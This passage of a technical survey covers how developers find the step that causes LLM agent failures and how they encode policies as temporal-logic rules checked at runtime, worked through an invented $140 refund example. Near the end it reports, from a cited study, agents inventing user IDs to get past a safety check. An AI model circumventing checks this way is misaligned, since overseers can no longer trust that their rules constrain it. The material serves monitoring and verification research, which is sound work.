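The refund run fits several failure categories. Under MAST, refunding an item the customer had kept counts as disobeying the task specification, and the reviewing model's approval counts as incorrect verification. Under TRAIL, step 3 could be a misread tool output, if the model mistook the order total for the amount due, or a failure to follow instructions, if it ignored the rule about returned items. The trace contains "$140 is due" in either case.

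The repair would depend on the cause. If the model misread the prices, `find_order` could show each item's price and return status more clearly. If it ignored the rule, the shop could move the policy into the instructions. If the reviewer had received only the order total, the shop would have to give it more information. A category label narrows the search but is not enough to choose between these repairs.

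Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that failures with different causes can look much the same. When an agent lacks information, another agent may have withheld it, the agent may have ignored it, or the system may have lost part of the conversation. These are three separate modes in MAST. The cause of step repetition is even harder to identify, since a vague prompt, a broken tool or lost history can all produce a loop.

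Some labels do identify a cause, or come close to it. When a service refuses a request because the agent has sent too many, the error code identifies the immediate problem. TRAIL has categories for several errors of this kind, and a harness can often detect them without a language model. But an earlier planning mistake may have caused the excess requests.

The frequency of a failure mode also doesn't measure how much harm it does. A common mode such as faulty checking can occur in runs that still succeed, while a rare mode may cause every run in which it occurs to fail. Counting labels is a reasonable way to decide which traces to read first, but to establish that an error caused a failure, a developer would have to correct that step and see whether the run then succeeds.

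## Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution means identifying the step that caused a run to fail, called the decisive step, and the agent or component that acted at that step. Researchers don't all define the decisive step the same way.

### Two definitions

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the task together with Who&When, a dataset of failed runs. Their definition depends on what would have happened if an agent had acted correctly at one step. Let F(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and F(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. Let τ^(t) be the run that results from replacing the action at step t with a correct one, keeping the earlier steps and adjusting the later ones accordingly. The decisive step of a failed run is then

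t* = min { t : F(τ^(t)) = 0 }.

In words, it is the earliest step whose correction would turn failure into success.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use another definition for their benchmark, TraceElephant. Let τ≤t be the first t steps of the run, and C(τ≤t) the set of all valid ways in which the system could continue from there. The decisive step is

t* = min { t : F(τ≤t followed by c) = 1 for every c in C(τ≤t) },

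the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. This definition allows for later checkers. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to notice, the verifier's step is decisive, because the run could still have recovered until then.

In the invented refund run, the model wrote at step 3 that $140 was due, the reviewing model approved this at step 4, and the agent paid at step 5. A correct action at any of these steps could have prevented the failure, so under the Who&When definition the failure step is the earliest, step 3. Under TraceElephant's definition it is step 4, because the reviewer's job was to check the amount, and after a rejection the model could have proposed $60.

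Identifying step 4 as the cause requires adding to the formula the principle that a checker is responsible for what it was supposed to catch. The formula alone would make step 5 the point of no return, because the agent could in theory still have paid $60 after the approval. The answer also depends on the shop's workflow graph, which sends a rejected amount to a staff member. If that person can only approve or reject the amount, no path leads from $140 to a $60 refund, and failure is already inevitable at step 3.

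The choice of definition matters in practice because it can determine whether a developer tries to repair the agent or the reviewer.

### Three simple methods

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled the agents for 126 of the runs. The other 58 are mostly longer and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web and read files. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels, or 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15–30% of their own labels and settled these by discussion.

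Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model as a judge:

- **All at once.** The judge receives the whole trace and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step.** The judge receives the trace one step at a time and stops at the first step that it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search.** The judge decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then receives only that half and decides again, until one step is left.

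They also tried a combination, in which the judge first names an agent from the whole trace and then goes through that agent's steps one by one. With GPT-4o as the judge, the results on the hand-built system were:

| Method | Tokens per run | Correct agent (%) | Correct step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17,106 | 57.0 | 4.4 |
| Binary search | 34,659 | 44.0 | 6.9 |
| Step by step | 87,720 | 36.0 | 7.9 |
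| Combination | 149,177 | 57.0 | 12.3 |

The all-at-once judge was the best single method for finding the agent, but it was barely better at finding the step than random guessing, which would be correct 4.2% of the time.

The judges' low accuracy may have been partly due to miscounting steps. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the annotators' instructions to the prompt. GPT-4o's all-at-once accuracy on the hand-built runs rose from 6% to 24%. Deng and colleagues later tested the methods on all of Who&When with newer models. With GLM-5.2, the all-at-once judge named the exact step in 17.9% of runs and came within one step in 46.7%, compared with 27.2% and 41.3% for the step-by-step judge. A developer who reads the neighbouring steps anyway may therefore lose little by using the all-at-once method, which is the cheapest.

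### Why binary search can do poorly

Binary search is less reliable on a trace than on a sorted list, where each comparison shows with certainty which half contains the item. In a trace, the mistake may be in one half and its most visible consequences in the other, so a judge can pick the wrong half and can't go back.

In the refund run, the method would first split the trace into steps 1–3 and steps 4–6. A judge could easily choose the later half because it contains the wrong payment. The judge would then no longer see step 3, or step 1, where the price of item B shows that $140 is wrong.

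The judge is also more likely to make a mistake when it has to make more choices. A trace of 29 steps requires about five choices. If the judge gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it finds the correct step in 0.8^5 ≈ 33% of runs.

Binary search was the worst of the three methods on TraceElephant, finding 12.9% of the steps with GPT-4o as the judge. Stronger models seem to choose the correct half more often. In Deng and colleagues' tests with three newer models, binary search found 31.5–37.5% of the steps in Who&When, more than either of the other simple methods. Results can also vary widely between datasets. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026), binary search with Qwen3.5-9B found 2.7% of the steps in Who&When's algorithm-generated runs and 59.9% of those in another benchmark, CORRECT-Error.

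### Full traces and TraceElephant

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the input it received. Chen and colleagues judged that a developer could not reliably find the decisive step from such a log in at least 21% of the cases. TraceElephant therefore also includes the full input to every call, the agents' configuration, the system's code, and a rerunnable copy of the system.

Its 220 failures come from 380 runs of three systems. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, produced 85 failures, and Magentic-One produced 91. The other 44 came from SWE-agent, a single agent that fixes software bugs. The labels for SWE-agent name a function, such as planning or tool use, instead of a separate agent.

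Three annotators labelled the failures and discussed the uncertain ones until they agreed. Before the discussion, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the responsible step. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The annotators divided the traces among themselves in this round, so it is unclear how many traces the two figures cover.

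Besides the three simple methods, Chen and colleagues tested an agent that searches the trace. It has tools for listing the outputs of all steps, opening the full input and output of one step, and submitting an answer. A further method adds re-execution:

1. The searching agent proposes up to three candidate steps. For each, it describes the mistake and what a correct output would have looked like.
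2. The harness replays the run up to a candidate step and changes that step's input to steer the model away from the mistake.
3. The system continues for three more steps. The method checks whether they match the expected behaviour and whether the old error returns.

The main results use GPT-4o as the judge and are averages over the three systems. In the first two columns of numbers, the judge also received the correct answer to the task or, for SWE-agent, the test results.

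| Method | Correct agent (%) | Correct step (%) | Correct step without the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.2 | 28.1 | 22.7 |
| Step by step | 60.9 | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| Binary search | 38.9 | 12.9 | 9.1 |
| Searching agent | 65.9 | 30.3 | 26.1 |
| Searching agent with re-execution | 66.7 | 33.3 | 27.6 |

Removing the inputs cut the searching agent's step accuracy from 30% to 19%, and removing the configuration and code as well cut it to 17%. The paper describes the 13-percentage-point difference between 17% and 30% as a 76% improvement, which is relative to the lower figure. The all-at-once judge's accuracy also dropped, from 28% to 16%, close to its 12.5–13.5% on Who&When's algorithm-generated runs. Leaving message content out of traces would therefore make failures considerably harder to diagnose.

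Re-execution added only three percentage points, or about seven of the 220 failures. The gain was half as large when the judge did not have the correct answer. Chen and colleagues limited the check to three steps because many runs fail later for other reasons, even after a good correction. The method therefore tests whether a correction improves the steps right after it, not whether it makes the whole run succeed.

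Early errors were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One's runs, the judge found 8% of the decisive steps that came early in a run, 19% of those in the middle and 52% of those that came late. This matters because most of that system's decisive steps come early.

### Following the error through the run

Later steps often look worse than the one that caused the failure. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe a run from Who&When in which a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page. The agent then tried and failed to recover over many steps, and a judge that rates each step separately may blame one of those steps instead. Several methods try to avoid this by working out which steps used the results of earlier ones.

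Deng and colleagues' system, DeFA, does this with two graphs:

1. A model infers the framework's message conventions, and ordinary code uses them to connect related steps, such as a tool request and its result.
2. A model adds an edge wherever a later step uses earlier content, such as a number in a calculation. This completes the event dependency graph. For long traces, the model receives one segment in full and summaries of the others.
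3. A model examines every step and lists the suspicious ones.
4. For each suspicious step, a model traces where the error came from and which later steps repeated, amplified or corrected it. The result is the failure propagation graph.
5. A final model call compares the steps in this second graph. It considers whether a correct action was possible at each one and whether it would have saved the run.

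For the refund run, the graph could look like this:

```
step 1 (prices) --+
                  +--> step 3 ($140 due) --> step 4 (approved) --> step 5 (paid)
step 2 (policy) --+
```

The information from steps 1 and 2 is correct, and the wrong amount first appears at step 3.

On Who&When, DeFA identified the exact step in 52.7% of runs with GLM-5.2, and in about 49% and 50% with two other models. The best competing system reached 43.5% with GLM-5.2, and AgentRx, which first checks a trace against a set of constraints, reached 38.6%. The propagation edges seem to matter, since accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2% when Deng and colleagues removed them from the final call but kept the same candidate steps. Long traces are still a problem. DeFA found only 17.2% of the decisive steps in runs of 33 to 130 steps.

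Shortening the trace before giving it to a judge can reduce distraction with less compute. DuoTrace, from *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), learns what successful runs look like, then keeps the most unusual 20% of the steps in a failed run, plus the steps directly before and after them in the chain of calls. On Who&When, this raised GPT-5's step accuracy from 16.3% to 29.9%. The average gain over six judges was 7.7 points.

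### High scores on planted errors

DeFA reached 80.3% on text runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark where even the simple methods found 64–72% of the steps. Who&When Pro deliberately causes its errors by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that such errors can leave their own traces. They trained a simple word-based classifier to score each step's written reasoning without access to the rest of the run. For two of the benchmark's agent systems, it identified the planted error in 95% and 100% of runs. In one of these systems, the agent's reasoning stopped at the planted error in 310 of 311 runs, so a program could find the error by checking where the reasoning stopped, without analyzing the text.

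Judges trained on that system's labels relied on the reasoning fields being accidentally empty after the error. They scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao filled those fields with ordinary text. The untrained judges lost at most 9 points. DeFA does not train on these labels, so it probably did not learn the same shortcut, but planted errors may still be easier to spot than natural ones. Its 52.7% on Who&When is the better guide to its performance on real failures.

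### Learning from failed runs without step labels

Experts need many hours to label steps, but a program can often detect that a run has failed. SOAP, a method by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, therefore learns from failed runs without labels showing where they went wrong.

SOAP first passes each step through an open language model and records the model's internal activations as a vector. It collects these vectors from many failed runs and uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find the main directions in which they vary. Most steps are ordinary even in failed runs, so these directions mainly describe ordinary behaviour. If q(v) is the average squared projection of a step's vector v onto a selected band of directions, the step's base score is

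S = 1 / (q(v) + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A step that fits the ordinary pattern poorly gets a high score.

SOAP then passes part of each score back to earlier steps. The weight w(i,t) measures how much attention the model pays to step i when it processes the later step t. The final score of step i is

S(i) + γ · Σ w(i,t) S(t) / Σ w(i,t),

with both sums over the later steps t, and γ between 0 and 1. If the approval and payment in the refund run looked unusual and the model attended strongly to step 3 while reading them, step 3 would gain from both.

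With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found 47.6% of the failure-causing steps in Who&When's algorithm-generated runs and 34.5% in the runs from its hand-built system. The best competing methods with the same model found 39.7% and 21.8%. On TraceElephant, SOAP found 35.7% for Captain-Agent and 23.2% for Magentic-One. The method is not entirely label-free, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labels from a fifth of each dataset to choose settings such as γ and the band of directions. A team without labelled failures would have to guess these settings or reuse another system's.

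### Newer models and the probe experiment

GPT-4o, the judge in many of these tests, dates from 2024. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models on Who&When using only prompts. The short transcripts, which come from the algorithm-generated systems, average 9 steps, and the long ones average 29.

| Model | Correct step, short (%) | Correct step, long (%) |
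|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8 | 25.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9 | 28.6 |

With GPT-4o in 2025, the best of the three simple methods found the step that caused the failure in about 26% of short transcripts and 9% of long ones. The newer models clearly did better on short transcripts. Their gain on long ones is less certain, because GPT-4o had already reached 24% with Ma and colleagues' improved prompt. The test was also small. Zheng and colleagues do not give its size, but all the percentages fit 63 short and 28 long transcripts, about half of each part of Who&When. If those numbers are right, each model got 7 to 11 of the long transcripts correct. The 95% confidence interval for the best of these scores, 11 out of 28, runs from about 24% to 58%, so these scores are weak evidence for ranking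 the models.

In their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues tested whether seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, fail at attribution because they lack the relevant information or because the information doesn't reach their output. They ran each transcript through a model and recorded the model's activations at the end of every step. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, to tell the labelled decisive step from the others. On a new transcript, they took the highest-scoring step as the probe's answer.

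They also tried to get the information into the model's own answer with a method they call grafting. It uses labelled examples to find which attention heads (small components of the model) tend to focus on the decisive step. Other heads strongly influence which step number the model outputs. Grafting takes a vote among the first group and adds the winning step to the signal from the second. The ranges below cover the seven models, with the best of three prompts for each.

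| Method | Correct step, short (%) | Correct step, long (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 11–24 | 4–18 |
| Probe | 37–48 | 18–29 |
| Grafting | 22–38 | 11–29 |

For every model, the probe found more decisive steps than the best prompt. Zheng and colleagues call the difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap". That name may overstate the result, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the prompted model was not. The probe may have learned what decisive steps in this dataset usually look like, as Xu and Gao's word classifier did with planted errors. In *RECAST*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's last-layer activations separate decisive steps from others only weakly until a further model learns to transform them.

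Grafting is better evidence that the small models contain usable information. It beat the best prompt for all seven models on both kinds of transcript, and it used the labels only to select a few heads, not to train a new classifier. The experiment does not show whether large models have a similar gap, because Zheng and colleagues had no access to the activations of the GPT and Claude models.

### Re-execution as a test of cause

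Ma and colleagues built DoVer to test a judge's answer automatically by correcting the suspected step and rerunning the system. DoVer divides a failed run into trials, each beginning when the system makes a new plan. For each trial, a model names a suspected step and writes a correction to either the plan or the orchestrator's instruction to another agent. The system then reruns from that step three times for each correction.

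DoVer sorts the hypotheses by the results:

- **Validated.** At least two of the three reruns succeed.
- **Partially validated.** Fewer than two succeed, but at least two carry out the correction and get noticeably further than the original run.
- **Refuted.** At least two carry out the correction, but without such progress.
- **Inconclusive.** Anything else, usually because the agents did not follow the correction.

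Across 234 trials with Magentic-One, DoVer validated 49 hypotheses, partially validated 16 and refuted 46. The other 123, more than half, were inconclusive. In one refuted case, a model had attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a data file. The agent followed the new instruction to open the file but still failed, because it had already opened the file in the original run. In one inconclusive case, the corrected instruction was to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for that. After Ma and colleagues added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three runs that had been inconclusive.

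A successful rerun does not prove that the hypothesis was right, because the run might have succeeded without the correction. If uncorrected reruns succeeded 30% of the time, at least two of three would succeed in 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 22% of cases. A developer should therefore also rerun the system from the same step without the correction and compare the success rates. The correction may also give the agent help it did not originally have. If a developer wrote "pay $60" into the refund agent's instructions, the rerun would succeed regardless of where the original mistake was.

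The invented shop could test steps 3 and 4 separately, using a copy of its database and a payment tool that moves no money. In one set of reruns, it would change the amount at step 3 to $60. In another, it would have the reviewer reject $140 at step 4. If both changes worked, the shop would know two places where it could have stopped the wrong payment.

### Does one decisive step always exist?

Some failures have no decisive step in the Who&When sense. Suppose the refund agent had written $140 and later also entered the wrong order number. Correcting just one of these errors would still leave a refund that was too large or went to the wrong customer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the actions after the corrected step are adjusted to be right. Jin and colleagues instead define the test as a rerun from the corrected step, in which the agent might well enter the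 wrong number again.

TraceElephant's definition works poorly for tasks the system could never have completed. If an agent lacks a tool it needs, failure is inevitable from the start, so the definition selects step 1 even if nothing went wrong there.

Other failures have several possible causes. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of Who&When's hand-built runs and considered the label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine, the system had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, it was unclear whether the orchestrator or the agent under it was at fault. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. The groups are small, but the gap suggests that part of a judge's measured error comes from the labels.

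In a larger study, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement was about strategy, such as whether an agent should have searched the web before writing code.

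These figures probably overstate the disagreement about decisive steps, since the experts could mark any number of steps and may have differed mostly on minor ones. TraceElephant's annotators, who had to choose one step by a stated rule, agreed fairly well. But annotators can agree because they follow the same rule, even when a failure has no single cause. In the refund run, annotators using the Who&When definition would all choose step 3, while those using TraceElephant's would all choose step 4.

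Some benchmarks therefore accept more than one answer. In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them, and score a judge on how closely its ranking matches theirs. They recommend combining answers from models made by different companies, which did better than asking one model three times. *POIROT* (2026) introduces a benchmark with combined faults in two multi-agent systems, one for clinical rehabilitation and one for algorithmic trading. A judge has to name every faulty agent and no others.

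A ranked list is also more practical for a developer, who can start with the steps that most judges identify and test a correction for each. Even imperfect diagnosis may be useful. DeFA misses the labelled step in about half of the runs in Who&When, but its explanations still helped when Deng and colleagues fed them into a system that writes reusable instructions for a spreadsheet agent. On 100 new tasks, the agent's success rate was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the system used its own analysis of failures.

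## Writing required properties as checkable rules

All these methods start from a run that someone knows has failed. A program can detect some failures by itself if a developer first writes down the properties a correct run must have.

### Kinds of property

Some rules concern only the form of one tool call, while others need the shop's records or the order of several steps.

| Kind | Example for the refund agent | Information needed |
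|---|---|---|
| Schema | The amount is a number | One tool call |
| Precondition | The order belongs to this customer | A tool call and the records before it |
| Postcondition | The payment record shows the requested amount | A tool call and the records after it |
| Invariant | Refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid | The records at every point |
| Relation between two steps | The amount paid equals the amount approved | Two steps |
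| Temporal rule | Approval comes before any refund above $100 | The order of the steps |

The $140 run satisfies all six rules in the table but refunds more than the price of the returned items. The table has no precondition that forbids this.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) counted which kinds of rules agents break. Their program checked each proposed tool call against a set of rules on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service test τ-bench. The agents used Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Of the 1,702 calls the program stopped, 34% lacked authority, such as the customer's confirmation, 32% did not fit the agent's tool interface, 24% lacked a required earlier step, and 18% were prohibited outright by the policy. These groups overlap. Two of the rules were stricter than the benchmark's policy, and without them the share lacking an earlier step would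 fall to about 16%.

### Safety and liveness

A rule is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite first part after which no continuation could satisfy it. The cap on refunds is a safety property because once the agent has refunded $140 for a $60 item, the rule stays broken even if the customer later sends the money back.

A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, such as a reply to every refund request. If a request waits three days for a staff member, the agent has not replied yet, but it still could. An unfinished run therefore can't violate the property, so a program that checks the property during the run will never find a violation.

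Once the run ends, it is clear whether the agent has met its obligations. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), the checking program reminds the agent of any open obligation at the end of a session and records a failure if the agent still does not meet it. A developer can also set a deadline. For example, if the reply must be the agent's next action, any other action breaks the rule immediately.

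### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for rules about time. Its formulas contain symbols that are true or false at each step. They combine these with the usual logical operators, ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if-then), and with operators for time:

| Formula | Name | True at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | always | φ holds at this step and at every later one |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds at this step or at a later one |
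| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds at this step or at a later one, and φ holds at every step until then |
| O φ | once | φ holds at this step or held at an earlier one |

LTL originally described infinite sequences, but agent runs end, so Xiao and colleagues use a version for finite traces. Sankar and colleagues use only past-time operators such as "once", which suit decisions about a pending tool call because they depend only on what has already happened.

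During a run, a rule counts as satisfied if every possible continuation would satisfy it, violated if no continuation would, and undecided otherwise.

### The approval rule as an automaton

Suppose `big` is true at a step that issues a refund above $100, and `ok` is true at a step where the reviewing model approves a refund. The rule that every refund above $100 needs an earlier approval is then

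G (`big` → O `ok`).

An equivalent formula without the past-time operator is (¬`big` U `ok`) ∨ G ¬`big`. In words, no large refund happens before an approval, or none happens at all.

A program can turn this formula into an automaton, a simple machine with a fixed set of states, by working out what the formula still requires after each step:

- After a step with neither symbol, the requirement is the same as before.
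- After `ok`, nothing more is required.
- After `big` without `ok`, no continuation can satisfy the formula.

There are three possible results, so the automaton needs three states:

```
               ok
  waiting ------------> approved
     |
     | big without ok
     v
  broken
```

It starts in `waiting`, and every event without an arrow leaves the state unchanged. On the failed refund run it behaves as follows:

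| Step | Symbol | State afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | none | waiting | undecided |
| 4 | `ok` | approved | satisfied |
| 5 | `big` | approved | satisfied |
| 6 | none | approved | satisfied |

The run passes. A developer can also use such an automaton to check a workflow graph before a run or to block a payment during one.

No arrow leads out of `approved`, so this approval would also cover every later large refund, on any order. Sankar and colleagues avoid this by tying a customer's confirmation to the exact action and its arguments, and letting the agent use it only once. The shop could treat the reviewer's approval the same way, but the rule would then have to refer to particular orders and amounts.

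### Rules with variables and arithmetic

The missing rule about returned items also needs such values. Let refund(o, x) mean that the agent refunds x dollars on order o, and let returned(o) be the total price of the items that the shop's records list as returned. The rule is

G ∀o ∀x (refund(o, x) → x ≤ returned(o)),

where ∀ means "for every". At step 5, x is 140 and returned(o) is 60. The comparison is false, so the run breaks the rule permanently.

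Plain LTL is propositional, meaning it has only a fixed list of true-or-false symbols. The symbol `big` contains a comparison with a constant, but both sides of the comparison in the new rule vary, and a separate symbol for every possible order and amount would be impractical. First-order logic adds variables, so one rule can cover every order and amount. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) checks first-order past-time rules with an existing program called MonPoly. One of its rules allows a medical flight to launch only if that mission received clearance and launch authority within a set time.

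Xiao and colleagues do the arithmetic outside the logic. At each step, ordinary code makes the comparison and passes only "true" or "false" to the automaton, which therefore stays small. The code can also keep running totals. The refund rule needs one, because two refunds of $60 for item B would each pass the check. If paid(o) is the amount already refunded on order o, the comparison should be paid(o) + x ≤ returned(o).

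Missing data can change what a rule permits. Kekatos and colleagues treat a comparison with an undefined value as false. If the shop's records had no entry for the order, x ≤ returned(o) would be false and the refund would break the rule. But a developer might have written the condition as ¬(x > returned(o)), which is equivalent when returned(o) is defined. With no entry, x > returned(o) would be false, so its negation would be true and the refund would pass. Sankar and colleagues avoid this by treating missing data as an error and refusing the call.

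### From written policies to rules

Company policies are usually ordinary text, so someone has to translate them into checkable rules. Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft rules from τ²-bench's retail, airline and telecom policies, then corrected the drafts by hand, producing 45 rules for 43 tools. They also have a computer-checked proof that their program applies the rules correctly, but the proof cannot show that the rules match the policy.

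*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) counts a translation as correct if exactly the same sequences of events satisfy it and the intended formula, even if the two look different.

Language models often translate requirements into logic formulas correctly, but not reliably. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. On the first try, GPT 5.2 was right 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. These models are about a year old, so current ones may well do better. Only two of the recorded errors were syntax errors. In 32 cases the formula omitted part of the requirement, and in 23 it could be true even when a system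 violated the requirement.

One requirement allowed a manual override except under two special conditions, and only 17% of the formulas for it were correct. A typical wrong formula permitted the override when neither condition held but did not forbid it when either did, so a system that always allowed the override would pass. A model could make the same mistake with the shop's policy by writing "if the reviewer approves, the refund may exceed $100", which does not forbid a large refund without approval.

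The models in this test could define their own symbols. Rules for an agent have to use symbols that the harness can evaluate, which may be harder. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o had to use given symbols and matched the intended meaning in only 14.7% of cases, even with five examples in the prompt. It often used the wrong symbols or invented new ones. GPT-4o is an old model and the benchmark was different, so the required symbols may not explain the whole gap. Xiao and colleagues reduce the risk of wrong symbols by having the model write a formula with placeholders, which ordinary code replaces with entries from a fixed list. A model translates the result back into plain language for a person to review.

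A rule can also be well formed and still make the agent useless. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a small open model extracted rules from τ²-bench's airline and retail policies five times each, producing 79 candidates for airline and 53 for retail. Most were duplicates, and the final sets had 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. Simple checks against the list of tools found that 29 of the airline candidates and 7 of the retail ones could not have worked as written. One turned "authenticate the user" into a ban on every tool before authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past authentication.

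These checks cannot find a rule that works as written but has the wrong meaning. For example, a telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the extracted rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when they are appropriate. Yu and colleagues caught this error by replaying recorded runs. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in the successful ones.

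People can find mistakes more easily if they review one small statement at a time. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) splits an access policy into such statements, and a person or a model approves each one. A language model then writes the full policy in Cedar, a language for access rules, and a verifier compares it with the approved statements. The result was equivalent to a reference policy in 89% of 200 test cases, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly.

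The verifier depends on the reviewer's reading of the terms. In one example, band members may download the band's new album. If the system stores "band member" as a general role, members of any other band can download it too, and no later check can detect the mistake.

Developers can also test rules on examples. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model turned an airline policy into 16 prohibitions in a single call, and these gave the expected verdict in 32 of 33 handwritten tests. However, such tests cover only the situations that their writer thought of.

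### Connecting events to symbols

Even a correct formula gives wrong verdicts if the program sets its symbols incorrectly. A call to `request_review` is not enough to make `ok` true, because the reviewing model may reject the amount. The agent's claim to have approval is not enough either. Yu and colleagues take facts only from tool results and the user's messages, but even these can need interpretation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes airline rules that depend on the customer's stated reason for cancelling, which a program has to extract from the conversation.

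According to *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026), the recorded information is sufficient only if any two runs with the same record require the same verdict. Suppose the checking program records that the reviewer approved a refund but not for which order. A run that refunds the approved order and a run that refunds a different one then produce the same record, so no formula can distinguish them, although only the first is acceptable.

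The program also has to distinguish attempted actions from completed ones. If the payment system rejects a $140 refund, the attempt belongs in the log, but the customer has received nothing. The program can also match a request to the wrong result. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) found that most of the τ-bench logs it examined reused tool call IDs, so a program that matched by ID had paired some completed actions with unrelated results.

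Rules with time limits depend on how the program counts events. Suppose an approval is valid for the next six events. If the program drops events that seem irrelevant, the approval stays valid for too long, as Ferrando warns. Kekatos and colleagues describe the opposite problem, where a single tool call can make several facts true at once, and the approval expires too early if the program counts each fact as a separate event.

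### What rules leave out

No event in the log shows whether an answer was helpful or whether the agent understood what the customer wanted. A second model could judge this, but the rule would then be only as reliable as that model's judgement.

Sometimes a rule can use observable facts instead. In one scenario from Kekatos and colleagues, an aircraft with a protective medical marking is about to carry ammunition across the front line. Whether this is a deliberate deception depends on intent, which no program can establish from the log. Their system therefore refuses the crossing based on the marking, the ammunition named in the cargo list, and the aircraft's position outside friendly airspace.

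Rules about tool calls also miss harm in the text of a reply. Sankar and colleagues tested attacks that cause this kind of harm on customer-service and travel agents. The attacks succeeded in 41.0% of runs without the rules and 30.2% with them.

Such rules arguably miss what matters most. The $140 run passed the approval rule, so a developer relying on that rule would have considered the run correct. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) calls this false assurance. It also cites a study in which a system blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user IDs to get past a check.

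Rules can also draw attention to trivial faults. In Xiao and colleagues' analysis of τ²-bench, 97–99% of Claude 3.7's successful runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. When this rule was counted, there was no task that Claude completed without a violation in all four attempts. When it was not counted, Claude did so on 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three domains.

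Many of the requirements companies care about are simple to check. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined the requirements in three benchmarks for specialised agents and found that ordinary programs could enforce 74% of them. Of these, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly on the arguments of a tool call. When the requirements appeared only in the prompt, agents violated enforceable ones in 20–78% of tasks. Adding the checks eliminated a large class of these violations, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before. This conflicts with the study cited by Dantas and colleagues, who describe it as a single result that needs replication.

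The 74% probably does not apply to agents in general, because Hong and colleagues chose benchmarks with clearly stated requirements. Of the 80 benchmarks they reviewed, 85% had none that a program could verify. Developers have much less to formalise when a general-purpose assistant has an instruction such as "refuse anything unsafe".

The $140 refund supports the reply more than the objection. The approval rule missed the error, but a rule that simply compared the refund with the returned items would have caught it. A refund of the correct amount, $60, would be harder to catch if the customer had wanted an exchange. The shop could require the customer to confirm "refund $60 for item B" before the payment, so that a rule could at least check for that event.

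## Checking a workflow graph before it runs

A developer can check some rules without running the agent, using a static check that examines every path in the workflow graph. Tests cover only the paths taken in the test runs. Xavier and colleagues describe an agent that sorts emails into urgent and normal. A developer adds a node that drafts replies to normal emails but forgets to add an edge from that node to the sending step. The agent then drafts these replies but never sends them. It raises no error, and a test with only urgent emails would not reveal the problem.

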